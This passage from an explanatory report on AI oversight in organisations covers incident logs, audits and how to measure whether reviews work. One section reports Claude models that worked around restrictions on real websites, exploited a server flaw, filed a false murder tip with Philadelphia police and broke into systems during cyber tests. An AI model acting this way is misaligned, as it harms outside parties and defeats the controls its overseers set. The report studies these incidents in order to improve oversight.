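Changes can also arrive faster than anyone can review them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Each fixed environment also needed a new certification. A freeze delays work, but without one the environments would have kept changing while reviewers checked them.

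### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models should not have taken on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a software flaw on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

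Most of these actions were what the company calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A list of an agent's permissions doesn't show everything it will do, so somebody also has to look at its actions.

The case with the clearest timeline involved the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and claimed that it might have information. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports. A list of permitted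 actions, such as "read pages", would have been safer here, because a list of prohibitions covers only what its writers thought of.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

These dates come from the police. Anthropic dates the notification a day later in its own note, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Detection took 72 of the 81 days, so neither faster paperwork nor a legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have shortened the delay much.

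Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also began moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's new safeguards blocked all the described cases in tests. Blocking known cases is a minimum requirement, and it is little evidence that the safeguards would block behavior nobody has seen yet.

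### How one team's incident becomes a rule for all

The October suspension was the last of several steps, each wider than the one before. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models broke into three organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, after someone misconfigured an outside partner's test environment. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An organization can therefore learn from other organizations' incidents, but only if someone reads about them and asks whether the same thing could have happened in its own systems.

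The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did in tests) but missed a separate batch. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth case, from January 2026. Identifying all the places where the problem could occur is more important than the number of transcripts searched.

Meanwhile, Anthropic paused the affected tests and built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a human. It then asked every outside organization that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a common set of practices, and adopted them itself. Under these practices, tests run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each evaluation. The model is told what is off limits through orders such as "You should not access the internet", which still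 apply if someone has left a connection open, when a claim such as "You do not have internet access" would be false.

These rules were for cybersecurity tests. The false tip came from a different kind of test. A search for escapes would probably have missed it, since submitting a form isn't an escape from a closed environment. The October suspension covered every internal evaluation, whatever its subject.

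A rule that broad also stops harmless work, because some evaluations need the live internet and teams that did nothing wrong have to wait. The rule seems justified while nobody knows which other tests have the same problem, and it is easier to accept because the company stated the condition for lifting it. But Anthropic decides for itself when it has met that condition, which is a weakness. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic had already planned an independent review of the summer's cybersecurity incidents with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

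The same sequence works on a smaller scale. Suppose a purchasing agent at the invented insurer fills in a form on a supplier's website and accidentally orders 200 chairs. The same day, the IT department blocks the agent from submitting forms. The oversight body then searches the "connections" field of the inventory and finds six other agents that can send data to outside websites. It suspends that ability for all six while their owners list the sites the agents need. From then on, the software lets agents submit forms only on listed sites. If the body had only reminded the purchasing department to be careful, an agent in another department, such as human resources, could still have caused a similar accident.

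### The incident log and near misses

An incident log records what went wrong with an organization's AI systems, as well as near misses, which are easy to forget because nobody got hurt. The false tip in Philadelphia came close to being a near miss. The police website marked it as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but ABC News notes that officials did not explain why it was marked. Whoever logs a near miss should record what prevented the harm, because it may have been luck.

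Public logs such as the AI Incident Database also record AI incidents. Its *Incident 1499* concerns a lawyer who reportedly used an Anthropic product to draft a court filing that contained invented quotations. The entry also includes the law firm's response, which was to promise safeguards and training. A reviewer could look through such entries before assessing a drafting assistant.

An internal log needs more detail. This invented entry is for the insurer's chatbot:

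| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Near miss |
| Happened, noticed, reported | 9 November, 12 November, 12 November |
| System and version | Customer chatbot, update of 4 November |
| What happened | It told a customer that her policy covered dental implants, which it doesn't |
| Harm | None. She could have faced a bill of €3,000 |
| What prevented it | She called to make sure, and an adviser corrected the answer |
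| Cause | The chatbot was still using last year's policy document |
| Other systems with this cause | Handbook search, complaints agent |
| Rule changed | Owners remove old policy documents from every AI system within one day |

The three dates distinguish slow detection from slow reporting, as in the Philadelphia case. The last two rows turn a chatbot problem into a rule for other systems, but busy employees are probably most likely to leave these rows blank. The oversight body therefore doesn't close an entry until both are filled in, even if only with "none".

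### How staff report problems

Employees will report more problems if reporting is easy and does them no harm. The invented insurer has one address for reports about any of its AI systems, so a claims handler doesn't need to find out who owns the tool that worries her. She describes what she saw and names the system, and someone answers within two working days. She can leave out her own name. As with unapproved tools, the company doesn't punish people for reporting their own honest mistakes.

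If a department never reports an incident, its systems may be running well, or its staff may not know where to send reports. The oversight body can ask the staff whether they know.

People outside the company also need a way to report problems. The police in Philadelphia could hardly have complained to Anthropic, because they didn't know an AI model had written the tip and Claude had left the name and contact fields empty. The insurer's agents therefore identify themselves as AI in every message and form they send, and give an address for complaints.

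### Retiring a system

Organizations also need to retire systems that still work but are no longer needed. Liao and colleagues describe a model at UW Health that predicted days with many emergency patients, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its regular staffing and no longer needed the extra shift, so it retired the model.

Nobody complains about a tool like that, so it can run for years after people stop using it. At each repeat review, the invented insurer's reviewer asks who used the system last month and what would happen without it. An owner who can't answer has a month to find out. If they still can't answer, the insurer switches the system off. The same applies if the owner leaves the company and nobody takes over.

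Before switching a system off, the owner checks the inventory for other systems that use its output. If the pricing model still reads a risk score from an old tool, removing the tool could distort premiums without anyone noticing. The IT department then ends the contract and cancels the system's logins and permissions, which is especially important for agents. The company keeps the logs and the review file for as long as the law requires, because a customer may still dispute a decision from last year. It also keeps the inventory entry, marked as retired, with the date and the reason.

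A few weeks later, someone should ask the former users how they do the work now. They may have switched to a free chatbot that the company doesn't know as well as the old system.

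## Testing whether the oversight itself works

At each repeat review, the invented insurer asks what would happen without a given AI system. That question is much harder to answer about its oversight body. If a review keeps a faulty claims tool out of use, nobody can identify the payments the tool would have delayed. Oversight bodies therefore tend to count reviews and approvals, and the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed struggled to define success.

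People usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most, as Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the workshop the example of New York City, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex, but not for disability. When advocates asked why, they heard that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

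### Five measures and how to game them

The invented insurer uses five measures. Each can improve while oversight stays the same or gets worse, so each has a safeguard:

| Measure | What the insurer counts | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems with an up-to-date review, as a share of all the systems the company probably has | Review the easy systems first | Report each tier separately |
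| Agreement | Kappa between first verdicts and blind second verdicts | Pick clear-cut cases, or let reviewers compare notes | Internal auditors draw the sample at random |
| Reviews that changed something | Reviews after which the system, its use or its safeguards differ from the proposal | Add trivial conditions | Count only changes that address a harm in the impact assessment |
| Overdue findings | Problems that an owner hasn't fixed by the agreed date | Extend the deadline, or accept the owner's word | Count from the first deadline and check the repair |
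| Incidents that review should have caught | Incidents in each tier whose cause a reviewer could have found by following the review standard | Report fewer incidents, or call them unforeseeable | Someone who took no part in the review decides |

Suppose that after a year the insurer has up-to-date reviews for 14 of its 20 high-tier systems, 27 of its 30 middle-tier systems and 58 of its 60 low-tier systems. In total, it has covered 99 of its 110 known systems, or 90 percent, but only 70 percent of the high tier, where a missed problem does the most damage. If the company has 10 more systems that it doesn't know about, total coverage falls to 82.5 percent.

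Of those 99 reviews, 33 led to a change, but 21 of the changes only corrected documents. The other 12 altered what a system could do to people. There is no ideal number of such changes. A low number, like a low refusal rate, can mean either that reviewers are lax or that proposals have improved, and the only way to tell is to read a few of the cases that led to no change.

The number of overdue findings is easier to interpret, but also easy to manipulate. If five findings are overdue and the oversight body extends the deadline for four of them, the count drops to one even though nobody has fixed anything.

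The last measure comes closest to the body's purpose, but it is the hardest to use. Once people know that the chatbot gave wrong answers about dental implants, the warning signs in its review file look obvious. The insurer therefore gives an outsider that file along with the files of three similar systems that had no incident, and asks which risks each reviewer missed. The outsider learns which system failed only after answering.

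The numbers will also be small, so a drop in incidents could be due to chance rather than oversight. Suppose high-tier systems have three such incidents in one year and one in the next. If each of the four incidents was equally likely to happen in either year, three or more would fall in the first year 31 percent of the time.

Near misses provide more data. The EU code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks developers of the most powerful models to track patterns that may be connected to a serious incident, such as data on near misses. A rise in reported near misses can be good news, since it may mean staff have started reporting them.

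### What internal auditors can check

The oversight body calculates most of these figures about itself, so someone independent has to check them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a division of work in which the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

An auditor at the invented insurer can pick ten AI tools she has seen employees use and look for them in the inventory, which tests whether the inventory is complete. She can also pick ten conditions from past approvals and check whether they are in force. If one condition is that foreign invoices never reach the claims tool, she can send a foreign test invoice through the system.

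She can also test the oversight body the way it tests overseers, by planting an error. For example, she and one department could submit a fictional tool whose test results leave out a group of customers. If the reviewers approve it without asking about that group, everyone can examine what they missed. One or two such submissions a year are probably enough, because each takes review time away from real systems.

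Schuett argues that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, particularly need internal audit. Their safety frameworks may require them to pause if safeguards are inadequate. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are fine. The people who build a model often evaluate it too. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to check whether the company follows its framework in substance or only complies formally. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

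Boards of directors depend on such information. OpenAI's directors briefly dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett says the crisis shows how much can depend on what directors know, but doesn't claim that auditors would have prevented it.

There are three main objections to internal audit. It slows work down, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers can also informally influence auditors, even those who report to the board. And auditors are only useful if they can recognize bad practices, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett accepts all three objections but thinks the benefits are larger, and recommends using outside auditors as well.

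The objection about skills seems the most serious for an ordinary company. An auditor who can't tell a good test from a bad one will only check that the test report exists, which the oversight body has already done. Studies from other industries that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

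Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three kinds of audit. Audits of a model's behavior give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and their findings go out of date quickly. Findings from audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay current longer. Audits of governance, meaning who decides and who can object, are the cheapest, and their findings stay current the longest.

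Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. They suggest auditing some subjects more often than others. An in-house audit team keeps secrets more easily than an outside firm but is less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

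### How common these arrangements are

Interview studies differ on how common oversight bodies are. Eight of the 17 people whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked at an organization with one, but only one of six German officials worked at an agency with a formal AI governance body. Neither sample is representative, so neither shows how common these bodies are among companies or public agencies in general. The largest US federal agencies must have a governance board, so counting those boards would show whether the agencies comply, but not whether the boards achieve anything.

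Developers of advanced models are easier to compare because many publish safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, scored five companies in the July 2025 edition of *Indicator Risk Governance* on having an internal audit function involved in AI governance. One scored 25 percent and the other four scored zero. All five scored above zero for using external auditors.

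The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) set eight companies' public documents against the EU code:

| Company | Who oversees risk, according to its documents | Audit in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Audits of its security program |
| OpenAI | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Independent audits of security controls |
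| Google DeepMind | Several internal councils | Only as an example of a safeguard |
| Meta | A leadership team whose members are unclear | None |
| xAI | Nobody identified | None |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No framework found | No framework found |

Even the two companies with firm audit provisions applied them to security, not to how they decide whether a model is safe to release. This omission matters because new legislation increasingly uses companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But as Schuett notes, a company may have structures it doesn't publish, so these comparisons partly measure how much companies disclose.

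Developers have since added some checks. Anthropic now promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also promises to update its board quarterly on reports of possible violations, including reports it couldn't substantiate. The policy doesn't say whether the internal reviewers are independent of management.

Anthropic also cites its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as independent validation of its risk frameworks. That standard requires internal audits, so someone must be auditing the company's AI management system within the certificate's scope. The auditors don't have to belong to a department that reports to the board.

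OpenAI says it conducts ongoing legal and compliance reviews and assesses its governance framework at least once every 12 months. If the assessment finds a departure from the EU code, the company will write a plan to correct it. The published framework doesn't mention an internal audit function. Lawyers and compliance staff normally belong to the second line, so their reviews aren't the independent check that Schuett proposed. This doesn't necessarily put OpenAI in breach of the code, which accepts an internal audit function "or equivalent".

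### Oversight for display

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethics boards and principles that make a company look responsible without changing what it does. Wilson and colleagues use a related term, "humanwashing" (modeled on "greenwashing"), for language about a "human in the loop" that makes a system look as good as possible and leaves out uncomfortable facts.

Companies have reasons to prefer the appearance of oversight. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under European data protection law apply only if a decision rests solely on automated processing, so a company benefits from even slight human involvement. Reputation is another reason. Schuett tells developers that the first to set up internal audit would probably get most of the favorable publicity, but also mentions a concern from research on external audit that organizations may care more about being seen to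 be audited than about the substance of the audit.

This shows a motive, but Wilson and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often companies act on it. The best-known failures are also ambiguous. Google closed its external council after a week, and Axon announced its school drones without first consulting its ethics board. But Axon's board had outside staff and published annual reports, which is more than a purely decorative board would need. It seems more likely that Axon valued the board's advice until it became inconvenient, though the difference may not matter much to the people affected.

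Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to look at records. Wolters Kluwer's *AI governance auditing explained* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software, sensibly advises auditors to ask for committee minutes, inventories and validation reports. At the invented insurer, an auditor would look for:

- the last system that the body refused, restricted or suspended, and logs showing that the decision took effect;
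- the date on which the body first heard of each high-tier system, and the date on which the company signed the contract;
- a decision that cost the company money or delayed something a senior manager wanted;
- every case in which executives overruled the body, with their reasons;
- what happened after the last three reports from staff.

The dates when the body first heard of each system are probably the best evidence, because contracts and emails make them hard to invent later. If the body heard of most high-tier systems only after the company had signed, it was approving decisions that other people had already made. A refusal is weaker evidence, since a body can refuse a project that nobody cares about.

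### A study that could show whether review reduces harm

Even an oversight body with excellent records might not reduce harm. The insurer could compare the number of harmful errors before and after it introduced reviews, but vendors' models may have improved in the meantime. It could compare departments with and without reviews, but the departments that volunteer first are probably the most careful.

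A staggered introduction avoids both problems. Suppose the insurer has 12 departments and draws lots to decide the order in which they start the new reviews. No department has the reviews in the first quarter, and two departments start in each later quarter until all 12 have them in the seventh. In each quarter from the second to the sixth, the researchers can compare departments that have the reviews with those still waiting. If harmful errors fall from 2 to 1.2 percent of decisions in the reviewed departments and from 2 to 1.9 percent in the others, most of the improvement probably comes from the reviews.

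The researchers can't rely on reported incidents, because reviews teach people to report them, so a department could appear to become more dangerous in the quarter its reviews began. Auditors must instead examine a random sample of decisions in all 12 departments from the start, without knowing which departments have reviews. They also need one definition of a harmful error, such as level 2 or above on the insurer's severity scale.

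To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 percent, such a study needs about 2,300 decisions with review and 2,300 without. At six minutes each, the auditors would need 460 hours to check them. But one faulty system makes many similar errors, so decisions from the same department aren't independent, and the study may need three times as many. Checking those would take 1,380 hours, more than a full round of reviews. Several insurers or hospitals could share the work, which would also show whether the result holds in more than one organization.

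The design doesn't suit systems that departments share. If three departments use the same chatbot, a review in one changes it for all three, so they should start together. The insurer can't postpone legal duties for the study, and the oversight body must still be able to suspend a dangerous system anywhere. The study also won't capture rare disasters. Making some departments wait is less of a problem, because the insurer doesn't have enough reviewers to start everywhere at once.

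It is unclear whether anyone has run such a study of an AI oversight body. The hospitals' accounts of their committees mostly describe procedures and count decisions, and Hadley and colleagues relied on interviews, so neither can show whether oversight reduces harm. At the National Academies workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University called for years-long randomized trials of AI systems that make predictions, but not of the committees that approve them. Schuett deferred research on whether internal audit works until a first developer had set it up.

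An organization that is about to create an oversight body can prepare for a later study with little effort. It needs to draw lots for the order in which departments join and, as a baseline, have someone check a few hundred decisions before the first review. Once every department has reviews, it is too late to collect that baseline.
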